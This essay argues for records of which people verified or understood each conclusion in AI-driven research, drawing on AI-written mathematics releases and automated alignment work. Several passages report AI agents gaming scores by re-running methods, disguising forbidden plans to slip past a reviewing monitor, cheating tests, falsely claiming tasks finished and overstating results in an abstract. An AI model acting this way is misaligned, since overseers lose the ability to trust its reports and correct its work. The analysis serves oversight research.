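# Keeping records of human understanding in AI-accelerated research

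## What a research pipeline's logs leave out

An understanding record is a proposed kind of file in which a research group notes, for each conclusion of a project, who checked it, who understands it, and whether people rely on it even though nobody has checked or understood it. Its parts already exist in laboratory notebooks, audits and software signing, but research groups seldom needed to combine them, because the person who reported a result had usually produced it and could answer questions about it.

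AI agents have changed that. An agent here is a language model that runs code, searches the web and works through many steps without a person directing each one. A few agents together can take a study from question to finished paper in under a day. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics manuscripts at once. Eigner, Süli and Hollós point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) that this is more than human referees can read in a reasonable time. AI companies also use agents in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, where a wrong conclusion can influence a decision to release a model.

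A *pipeline* is the sequence of steps that turns a research question into reported conclusions. A *claim* is one of those conclusions, worded so that it could turn out to be wrong.

### One study, step by step

For *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had AI agents choose and carry out five studies, and published the records of all five. In the last, run 018, one OpenAI model did the research, another criticised its choice of question, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed the draft. Fujimura set only a broad area, societal problems that an agent can study with open data, and the agent chose wetlands. It asked whether satellite embeddings help to match wetlands that flood in similar ways. Each embedding is a list of numbers in which a model summarises a year of satellite data about one spot.

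| Step | What the agents did in run 018 | What the run's files hold |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Wrote 17 candidate questions, sent the top five to the critic, chose one after an hour | Candidates with scores and reasons; the critique; the agent's decision on each point |
| Literature search | Looked for earlier work on the top five and checked what the critic cited | Topic-selection records |
| Code | Wrote a main model and six control models | Commits (saved versions) and a description of the computing environment |
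| Experiment | Ran everything on one laptop | Plans, committed before the experiments; run outputs; a timeline |
| Analysis | Drew 17 claims for the final paper | Each claim with its evidence, and a mark on the 13 that were exploratory |
| Write-up and review | Drafted the paper, received ten findings from the reviewer, revised | Tagged first and final versions, the review, the reply |
| Human approval | Asked for none | A log of every input from outside: no research advice, no permission requests |

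The documentation is unusually full. The files include the prompts and replies of each call to the critic, and a single command regenerates every number, table and figure in the paper. When the reviewer ran that command, the resulting paper matched the submitted one byte for byte.

Yet none of it shows whether a person followed the reasoning. The intervention log has a place for advice and permissions, but not for reading. The files would be the same whether Fujimura worked through the final paper line by line or skimmed it.

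Other pipelines have the same gap, even where people take a larger part. The AI Scientist, described by Yamada, Lange and colleagues in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), generates ideas, searches the literature for near-duplicates, writes and runs code, and drafts a paper that an automated reviewer then scores. After each experiment it takes notes in the style of a lab journal, which it uses in its own later planning and writing. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) prints the instruction that told its agents to log the work completed, the decisions made and the files edited, all of which concern the agent. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for drafting manuscripts, comes closer, since the manuscript's owner has to approve the work at set points. But an approval is weak evidence of thought, because it leaves the same name and time whether the owner understood the step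 or approved it without understanding it.

A scientist who audits an autonomous system wants to know what evidence supports a given claim and who or what accepted it. In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) review the general-purpose tools, which were built to answer other questions. Tracing software shows which model call followed which, an experiment tracker shows which run produced a metric, and version control shows which lines of a file changed. Yin and colleagues therefore propose logging every claim as a separate object, linked to its evidence and to the result of each check. That would be a large improvement, but the checker may be a script, a theorem prover or a human reviewer, and the scheme does not require human reviewers to record what they did or what they could explain afterwards.

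A record of understanding still needs logs underneath it, because a person who wants to check a claim needs something to check it against. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) compared AI auditors that saw only a finished paper with auditors that also had the logs and code. The second group detected all four of the tested flaws far more accurately. One of these flaws was post-hoc selection, in which the agent runs many experiments and reports only the flattering ones, and this is harder to hide in a full log than in a paper.

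### Claim, artefact and verdict

Even when software does the checking, it still matters who read what. Eigner and colleagues show why by distinguishing the claim, the artefact and the verdict. The *claim* is what the author states. The *artefact* is what somebody runs or checks to support the claim, such as a script, a data file or a formal proof. The *verdict* is the tool's output, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05".

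Eigner and colleagues use an example from school calculus, the claim that the largest value of f(x) = x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. To check it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs written in a formal language, an agent has to turn the claim into a formal statement, which it can do in two ways. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.36788, at x = 1, so a statement that the maximum is exactly 37/100 is false, but a statement that it lies between 0.365 and 0.375, which treats 0.37 as a rounded figure, is true. Eigner and colleagues ran both versions, and Lean confirmed a disproof of the exact one and a proof of the rounded one. Both results are correct, but which one applies to the original claim depends on what its author meant, which Lean can't check.

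A passing check is good evidence about the artefact, but the artefact sometimes doesn't match the claim. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who sees a paper with a Lean file will tend to assume that the file certifies the paper.

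Experimental work has a similar problem. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled by hand 256 numerical claims from 18 papers that AI agents had written. Some of the numbers lacked proper support. About four in five of these were in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, metric or run than the one the paper named. An automatic check that only searches the files for the number passes between 87% and 95% of these misattributed figures. The four-in-five share may not hold beyond the single benchmark the sample came from, but any check that searches only for a value will have the same weakness, because it ignores where the value came from.

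### Accepted, machine-checked, verified, understood

Four words are enough to describe how a claim stands.

- A claim is *accepted* when people rely on it although no person has verified it.
- It is *machine-checked* when a tool, such as a proof checker or a test suite, has passed an artefact that supports it. The pass covers the artefact and nothing more.
- It is *verified* when a named person has carried out a check that could have shown it to be false.
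- It is *understood* when a named person has passed a stated test of explaining it and predicting what would change it.

A claim can pass a machine check and still be only accepted, not verified. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman admits to believing results that Lean has passed, and calls this basically an appeal to authority. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI question-answering systems, reports that software has re-checked every row of its list of claims, but that independent human sign-off "is still pending". For a claim to count as *verified*, a person has to compare the artefact with it, which the tool cannot do.

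Verification and understanding can each occur without the other, so the list is not a series of steps leading up to understanding.

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem about prime numbers until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how, within a day, volunteers compiled the code, ran several independent proof checkers on it, and confirmed that the theorem it proves is identical to a statement that number theorists had already vetted. This was verification in the full sense, since people took responsibility for the match between claim and artefact, but it did not give them an understanding of the proof. Alpöge published no explanatory paper and wrote in a post, "I figured I can't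 produce anything readable anyway" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran four machine checks, all of which passed, and began a guide for human readers. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and rests on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not yet prove outright (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

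A claim's status can also differ from person to person. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and in November 2026 a startup announced an AI-produced proof. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone over it and understood it. The claim was therefore accepted for Aaronson and understood for the experts, though a strict record-keeper would ask how the experts' understanding had been tested. Expert understanding is not always available as a reason to believe a proof. A month earlier, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, had written that some of the major results in OpenAI's release carried Lean certificates, but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs.

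The opposite failure is an argument that everyone can follow but nobody has checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example. The claim is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument is that the roots are −1, counted twice, and 1, counted once, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are non-negative. This argument is wrong, though a reader can quickly follow it and repeat it to a colleague. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1; the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user gave ChatGPT the bad argument and asked for it as a Lean proof, the model corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a proof that compiles. The claim is true and machine-checked, but the reader still believes a wrong argument for it. That reader would pass a test of understanding that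 only asked for the argument back.

Run 018 had the same problem with data. Its first abstract reported that satellite embeddings improved wetland matching beyond what terrain and surface water could achieve. But the agent's planned controls, which included embeddings shuffled so that they no longer corresponded to their locations, produced changes as large as the real embeddings did. Before seeing any results, the agent had written a rule for qualifying the claim in such a case, but the abstract left out the qualification. Every number was reproducible, so re-running the code could not expose the problem. The AI reviewer found it by checking the abstract against the controls, and the agent then restated the main result as "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established". By the definitions above, even the corrected claim is only machine-checked and accepted, because an AI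 reviewer can be very good at finding errors, as it was here, but is not a person who will answer for the claim later.

### Who would consult the record

A pipeline's understanding record is the full set of its *entries*, each a dated note of who verified or understood one claim, and how. At least three kinds of reader would want such a record, and they need different things from it.

A researcher who builds on a result needs to know exactly which statement somebody checked. Bastounis and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. An estimate in the written paper controls a function with four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper's estimate is wrong, and the Lean proof establishes the final theorem either way.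 But anyone who wants to reuse that estimate cannot rely on the machine check. They would have to verify the estimate themselves or find someone who has, and an entry would name that person.

A manager deciding whether to deploy a model has less time and a narrower interest. Suppose the case for release includes the claim that a monitoring system catches 95% of attempted sabotage. The manager needs to see whether the decision rests on claims that everyone has accepted without checking, and whether a person has confirmed that the 95% belongs to the version about to ship, but doesn't need to understand the monitor itself. Alfaqeeh and colleagues phrase the manager's question about any such figure as "which run produced it?" They stress that a number isn't false just because a checker fails to trace it, and most of the untraced numbers in their sample turned out to be sound when people looked.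 Likewise, when a claim is unverified, it makes more sense to have someone check it than to reject it.

An outside auditor has to consider that the record may be unreliable. Yin and colleagues want an auditor to be able to find every final claim that lacks evidence, and every accepted result that no independent evaluator has examined, without reading thousands of log lines. Alongside the signature, the entry for a human sign-off has to record which version of the artefact the person examined, what they did with it, and what outcome would have made them refuse to sign. It needs enough detail that a stranger could repeat the check and possibly get a different answer.

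## What alignment labs and mathematicians record today

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a study in which its model, Claude, did most of the work of alignment research, from reading the literature to training and testing. The software that ran the study keeps strict records of what each agent proposed and which code it ran, but finding out who read any of it is much harder. Mathematicians have the same difficulty with AI-written proofs, but they have argued about it in public for most of the year, and some now explicitly ask for a record of human understanding.

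### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude agents repair ten known faults of language models, one fault at a time. The list includes deception, where a model under pressure states something it privately knows to be false, and sycophancy, where it gives in to a user's mistaken belief. Public benchmarks already exist for all ten, so a score decides whether a repair works. (Researchers disagree about whether AI can safely take over alignment problems that have no such score.)

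Five agents work on a fault in parallel, for up to 48 hours. An agent reads a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, chooses a method and writes the code. It then trains a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program, the evaluator, scores the trained model and posts the result for the other agents to see. The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

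closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

On one hallucination benchmark, for example, the untrained model scores 0.577, so a method that raised this to 0.789 would close half the gap to 1. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so it is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement.

The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per fault. The share of the gap closed by the best method ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. After up to eight hours' work, 28 people with at least a year in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not revise an idea after seeing its score, and because the best of roughly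 150 noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. The size of the lead also depends on whether the agents are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. For deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% with an average of 20% for six human proposals, but adds that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

The contents of the records matter because the agents' output is already close to the models that Anthropic sells. In another experiment, a weaker Claude model wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version.

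The agent has to write a *mini-paper* for every method before any training starts. The mini-paper sets out the motivation, at least five related papers, the training objective, the data and the settings, and declares any outside models or benchmark data. The software freezes the text under a permanent identifier and later attaches it to the score, so the agent can't revise its account of what it was trying once it knows what worked. But freezing protects only what the agent wrote beforehand. In Fujimura's wetlands study, the agent also committed its plans in advance, and the misleading sentence appeared in the abstract, which it wrote afterwards.

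Two AI monitors then read the code. One enforces three rules, which forbid training on data from the agent itself or another leading model, using benchmark data, and using any larger model as a source of data. The other compares the code with the mini-paper and rejects the method if the two differ in substance or if the paper omits a detail that a reader would need to repeat the run. This second check is unusual because it tests whether the written description matches the code, which ordinary test suites don't do. Approval covers only one exact version of the code, so the agent has to apply again after any edit. The evaluator doesn't score code without a current approval.

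After each run, another monitor searched the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever it flagged. Claude confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, the agent had re-run an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, the agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewing monitor would pass it. None of those eight reached the top three on a leaderboard, but they show that an agent sometimes writes its description to get past a reviewer, which matters to anyone who later relies on the mini-papers. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because the current model tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but adds that future models might not.

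All this is good evidence of which code produced which score and some evidence that the code matches its description, but no evidence that a person has read the description. Chen and colleagues explain that the agents try too many methods for anyone to check them all by repeating the runs, which is why every method comes with a paper that a person could follow. But the harness (the software around the agents) never requires a person to follow that paper, and AI monitors give the approvals. Even the overview of the agents' proposals relies on a list of method types that a Claude agent drew up and on complexity ratings from another Claude model.

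Chen and colleagues describe one round of reading by hand. Before admitting a benchmark, they looked through roughly 25 of its raw examples and 25 model responses, and could have rejected the benchmark based on what they found. This reading checked the benchmarks, but it did not test whether a given method does what its mini-paper claims.

The researchers probably read much more than that. They present the best human idea and the best agent method for deception one after the other, and note that both work by training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. This would be hard to notice without following both. Still, a manager who wanted to use the agent method could not tell from this remark which of the three researchers had worked through it, or how far.

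Reading all 1,601 mini-papers would have taken about 400 hours, even at an optimistic 15 minutes each, and the methods get more complex as a run goes on. But somebody could read the ten winning methods in an afternoon. The software already ties each AI approval to an exact version of the code, and it could store a person's name and a note of what they checked in the same way.

### OpenAI's proofs, from February to October

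OpenAI changed how it vouched for AI-written proofs in 2026. Outside experts checked its main result in May, and from August it relied mostly on Lean. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presents attempts at ten research-level problems and warns that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

In May the company had a result that justified such a review. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians had come to believe that square grids were essentially the best arrangement. An OpenAI model found better ones, with n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI reported that outside mathematicians had checked the proof and written a companion paper to explain it. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), nine of them publicly signed the 19-page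 paper, and one of the nine, Will Sawin, later showed that δ can be 0.014. The mathematicians were not formally tested on the proof, but explaining it in print and then improving its result, as Sawin did, is very strong evidence of understanding.

By August the method was different. OpenAI published ten results in 249 pages, each with a proof in Lean. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. The release includes a small file called formalization.yaml, which lists twelve main results and gives, for each, the exact name of the formal theorem, the file that contains it and the axioms it uses. A reader can therefore compare the claims with the artefacts by reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. noze found that the file's review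 field reads "agent-reviewed". This label covers the whole set, and readers can learn from it that an AI did the reviewing, which many longer documents leave unclear.

OpenAI first released 722 manuscripts in October and had removed three of them over a sign error by 8 October, as Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports. That leaves 719, in 372 families of related papers. A public history file tracks the changes. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 further proofs that had needed repairs, and considered this normal for frontier mathematics.

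About 42% of the top-line results (300 across the 719 manuscripts) have Lean formalisations. Eigner and colleagues quote the warning in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The 42% figure somewhat overstates how many main theorems a machine has checked. Excluding the mismatched cases that the Xena blog found leaves roughly 250, or 35% of the manuscripts.

Four days after the release, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This check is quick for some results. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics. A number theorist might verify that the statement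 matches the claim in minutes, but understanding the 199-page paper could take months. Other results are harder to verify. A 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new papers from the same release, so anyone who signs for it also has to decide whether to accept those two.

OpenAI was fairly open about its failures. It gave the model about 4,000 problems and counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 234 solutions, which is 6% of the problems it tried. Readers need that figure to judge how selective the release was. OpenAI published less about human readers. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the Lean files, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing cost, and funding for workshops and conferences on understanding the major results. It does not mention which papers anyone at OpenAI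 has read, or which ones anyone understands, and the promise of workshops suggests that much of the understanding was still to come.

The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a month later, had both a Lean certificate and expert readers. These checks complement each other because Lean detects gaps in a long calculation that a tired reader would miss, while an expert can notice that a formal statement doesn't quite match the conjecture. Aaronson is very well placed to report on the proof, since he co-posed the conjecture, but someone who believes it because of his blog post is still relying on one person's account of what other people understood. In an understanding record, each expert would state firsthand which parts they worked through and what they could explain afterwards.

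### What mathematicians ask of authors

Sixteen academics wrote the Leiden Declaration, an early collective response, after a workshop in the Netherlands and published it in June 2026. According to noze's summary, it lists five risks: unreliable results, missing attribution, dependence on closed systems, distorted incentives, and the loss of researchers' freedom to choose their own questions. The first concerns verification, since a proof can look convincing and contain an almost invisible error.

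In a September statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, accept that AI can now solve major problems but treat solving them as a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. If they are right, a proof that Lean has verified but nobody can follow serves only part of its purpose, however certain the theorem is.

OpenAI's response to that statement led to a new body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), as *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) explains. Hairer, one of its nine members, stresses that the group is independent and takes no money from AI companies. The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) starts from an old norm that a paper's authors should understand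 its argument, have verified it themselves, and take full responsibility for it. One signature could cover all three for a paper written by hand, but a company can take responsibility for an AI-written proof that none of its staff understands.

AGMAI sorts AI-generated papers into two groups. If a mathematician fully understands the paper, they should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it in the usual way. If nobody understands it yet, the lab should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The lab should also formalise the proof or state exactly how far the formalisation has got, and report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve. It should then help pay for the work of understanding the paper, without directing that work.

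OpenAI consulted the group and followed part of this advice in October. It published the number of attempts and a rough cost, but it published prompts for only ten of the proofs and used its own repository, although AGMAI had asked for one that no lab controls. The sorting may be the most useful item on AGMAI's list. It would be easy to adopt, since each paper needs only one extra line with the name of a person who understands it or the word "nobody". It is also crude, because a 200-page proof will often have a reader who is sure of only the first half.

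In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), the 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard in October ask that authors "collectively understand a paper at a granular level" and take responsibility for its claims. They add that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this. "Collectively" allows one author of a joint paper to understand the geometry and another the estimates, so a reader with a question needs to know whom to ask. The summit's model for larger groups would help, because it lists each participant's role, including validation, as laboratory sciences do. The report also recommends that departments give credit for turning an AI-produced proof into readable mathematics. This may do more for understanding than any rule about authorship, since a young mathematician now gains little by explaining a theorem that a machine has already proved.

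### Where libraries put the human reviewer

People who maintain collections of Lean code face a practical version of the same question and have answered it differently. Mathlib holds contributions to a high standard of human review. Lean Pool, which takes in projects that don't fit Mathlib, instead uses automatic style checkers and a language model's judgement, and it has grown to 129 projects and about 900,000 lines. In Tau Ceti, AIs write everything, while people direct and review the roadmaps, which are plans for what to formalise. Each collection publishes its policy, so a user can tell roughly what kind of review a theorem has had. But the policy covers the whole collection, so it doesn't show whether anyone closely examined the particular theorem the user needs.

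Two other proposals give a person a more direct role in checking the claim. *Aims and scope*, from the formalised mathematics journal AFM, describes comparing formal statements with informal ones as "a difficult and inherently human part" of reviewing, and expects authors to point out possible mismatches themselves. *Definition of a peer-reviewed formalization*, by the GitHub user loefflerd, would reserve that label for code that an independent, named Lean expert has judged satisfactory. The expert may be named through an established body, which makes the condition weaker than it looks, because a later reader can question a person more easily than a committee. The first criterion on the expert's list is whether other projects can reuse the code, so the label would cover more than the match between statement and claim.

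Outside mathematics, the chemists Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov have built a harness that records every attempt, every reply from Lean and every human decision. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) describes how it works. An agent proposes a model of a scientific problem and the assumptions behind it, Lean checks that the conclusion follows, and a human researcher accepts or rejects the assumptions and the conclusion. The chemists tried the harness on four small problems, such as how long a cup of coffee takes to cool, with two different agents on each. Lean checked each proof in full, and the human reviewer had to read between 16 and 97 lines per proof, about an eighth of the total. In the most laborious case, an estimate of the number of fish in a lake, one agent needed 43 Lean checks and six human reviews.

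These are toy problems, and approving 30 lines about coffee is easier than approving a safety case. But logging added no work for the reviewer, because the decisions passed through the software anyway. The log records only approvals and rejections, so it would not show whether the reviewer could name, a week later, the assumption the answer depended on most.

The table sets these practices against three questions. "Not recorded" leaves open that somebody did the work and didn't write it down.

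| Practice | Was it machine-checked? | Did a person verify it? | Did a person understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods from Anthropic's automated researchers | Yes: AI monitors passed the code and an evaluator scored the trained model | Not recorded method by method; people did inspect samples from the benchmarks | Not recorded, though each method has a paper meant for human readers |
| OpenAI's unit-distance proof, May | Experts did the checking | Yes, and nine signed a companion paper | Yes, to judge by their explanation and Sawin's sharper result; no formal test |
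| OpenAI's ten results, August | Yes, all ten | Review status reads "agent-reviewed" | Not recorded; people helped to prepare the manuscripts |
| OpenAI's release, October | About 42% of top-line results | Not recorded at release | Not recorded; workshops to follow |
| Aaronson–Ambainis proof, November | Yes | Yes, by experts | Yes, on Aaronson's report; no stated test |
| Lean Pool | Yes | Not required; a language model judges | Not required |
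| Tau Ceti | Yes | People review the roadmaps | Not recorded |
| Harness of Medvedev and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with each decision logged | Not tested |

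## Deciding which conclusions a person must understand

A lab whose agents produce hundreds of claims a month can't have people understand all of them, and some people doubt that anyone needs to. Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, describes two camps. One measures scientific progress by correct results, such as proofs and cures, whether or not humans helped produce them. The other puts human understanding first, because people need it to fit new findings into what they already know and to inspire the next generation. In a talk, Terence Tao tested these intuitions by asking whether people would be comfortable with a cancer treatment from an AI if it had a formal certificate of correctness and a successful phase 3 trial, but no human understood how it was found. Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome it.

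The critics are right about the patient, but the example includes a phase 3 trial, in which many people took the drug and researchers counted who got better. Claims about the safety of an AI system seldom have comparable evidence. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains why. Researchers can test an idea directly or on a safer stand-in, such as a petri dish instead of a patient. A developer who wants an AI to make money can increase the risk gradually, starting with a virtual trading account and then moving to a real one. But nobody can test whether a superintelligent AI is aligned by releasing it and seeing whether it causes a catastrophe.

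Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argues that one aim of science is lasting collective human understanding, and that this would remain true even if AI outperformed every human scientist. On this view, a lab may delegate a research task if the scientific community can still explain, defend and contest the resulting claims, and if accountable people still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. The test applies to the community as a whole, so not every claim needs a human reader.

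### How errors get past reviewers

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a more urgent argument. They imagine agents and people working together to estimate how likely the next AI model is to be scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents are not sabotaging the research.

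Some research tasks are crisp, meaning that experts reliably agree on whether a proof is correct or a program works. Others are fuzzy and have no clear standard of success. People do many fuzzy tasks well, such as spotting a bus in a photograph, but make systematic errors on others. Bowkis and colleagues include among these error-prone tasks a central task of alignment research, deciding what an indirect test, such as an honesty benchmark, implies about a much more capable model.

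Training makes this worse because developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Many mistakes are still crude. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples.

Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as scheming_test.py, where the model taking the test can see the name. And some alignment solutions may eventually depend on concepts that people can't follow, and then no reviewer could find an error in them.

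Even a set of sound papers can mislead when someone adds them up. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of how models behave. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a lab starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not. Each paper reports a test that a non-scheming model always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose the shared theory has a 10% chance of being false, in which case a scheming model would pass everything. After ten passes the probability is

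(0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.1) / (1 + 0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%. An eleventh test of the same kind would barely change this. If somebody examined the theory until only 1% of doubt remained, the figure would fall to about 1%.

Other sciences survive errors like these because later work exposes them. Physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether until the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea, and the delay did no great harm. But an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a lab to deploy a misaligned model before anyone found the mistake.

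Bowkis and colleagues argue from mechanisms rather than a count of errors, and they leave the experiments that would measure the problem to future work. If they are right that errors gather where reviewers don't see them, a reviewer's feeling that a paper makes sense is weak evidence, and an hour spent on a check that could fail is worth more than an hour spent reading the text and agreeing with it.

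### The case for relying on human judgement a while longer

Leike (2026), who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*. Leike argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They will be able to understand the model's work because it is in their own field. If the model has poor taste in experiments, the lab can let it try a great many, filter the findings and have it replicate the most interesting ones many times. Decisions that need taste take up only a small share of alignment researchers' time, so automating the engineering would help enormously even if people kept making those decisions.

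Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, objected in a reply to the post that repetition doesn't help against a shared mistake. Separate groups of human scientists make different errors and correct them by criticising each other, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same error each time. Pfau added that every part of research involves judgement. An agent that writes a codebase decides how to structure it, what to plot and which patterns to mention, so a reviewer can't inspect the judgement calls separately from the rest of the work.

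Most of those small decisions probably don't matter much. As long as people evaluate the important results, they can notice a recurring error and tell the agents to avoid it. Replication is also good at catching results that came from luck, such as when an agent picks the best of 150 noisy scores, but it can't show that everyone was measuring the right thing.

Leike concedes that Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without making much progress. He also concedes that once models become more capable than the people reading their work, alignment work would largely mean raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or entirely rely on. So the disagreement is largely about how long human evaluation will keep working. In the meantime, both sides' arguments give a lab reason to have people examine the most important results.

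Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a paper, from evaluating the process that produced it. With human colleagues, people do both at once, usually without noticing, because they have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get the answer right. That evidence is harder to get for an AI, so the paper itself needs more scrutiny. Researchers can also study the process, by testing how an agent behaves on tasks with known answers or by looking at its internal workings. This may justify trusting a claim, but a person who trusts it because the agent is usually reliable has not understood it, and an entry should record that.

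How well reading works depends on the kind of claim. Carlsmith describes "number go up" research, where researchers judge results by a metric, and ordinary empirical science, where they interpret experiments and run more. Humans have a good record in both, but a much weaker one in conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where the only way to evaluate an argument is to think about it and argue. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that empirical work will get most of the way to a trustworthy automated researcher, but expects any safety case to be partly conceptual, since someone has to combine varied evidence into one estimate of risk.

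The choice of metric is conceptual as well. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) therefore separates it from running experiments, and warns that optimising for today's best alignment metrics could produce worse alignment than following a well-reasoned training process. The automated researchers at Anthropic worked only on faults that have public benchmarks, so the claim in that work that a person most needs to understand is that each benchmark measures the fault it is meant to measure. People are also least reliable on claims of this kind, so it would be sensible to have two reviewers assess such a claim separately and to record any disagreement.

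*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, questions whether labs can leave all this until agents improve. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, because they assume research productivity will rise with AI capability. The paper argues instead that structural barriers are the main obstacle and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. Reviewers' time is one example, since a better agent can write more papers within a day but a lab needs months to hire and train someone who can judge them.

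### Approving only the assumptions

Medvedev and colleagues propose to save that time by having people approve only the assumptions and the conclusion of an argument, while Lean checks everything in between. In one of their test problems, ten balls drawn from a box of 50 have all been black, and the task is to find the probability that the next one is black too. Across similar boxes, the share of black balls has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A short derivation in plain language can look convincing without stating that drawn balls aren't put back, or which family of probability distributions the boxes come from. Lean won't accept the proof until the agent has written down such assumptions.

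With a beta distribution, the usual choice for an unknown proportion, the answer is about 0.82 if the 0.1 describes the boxes themselves. An agent could misread the 0.1 as the spread of an underlying rate at which somebody fills the boxes, and would then get about 0.84. Lean would accept either proof, so a reviewer of those lines has to compare the assumption with the original question to tell which proof answers it.

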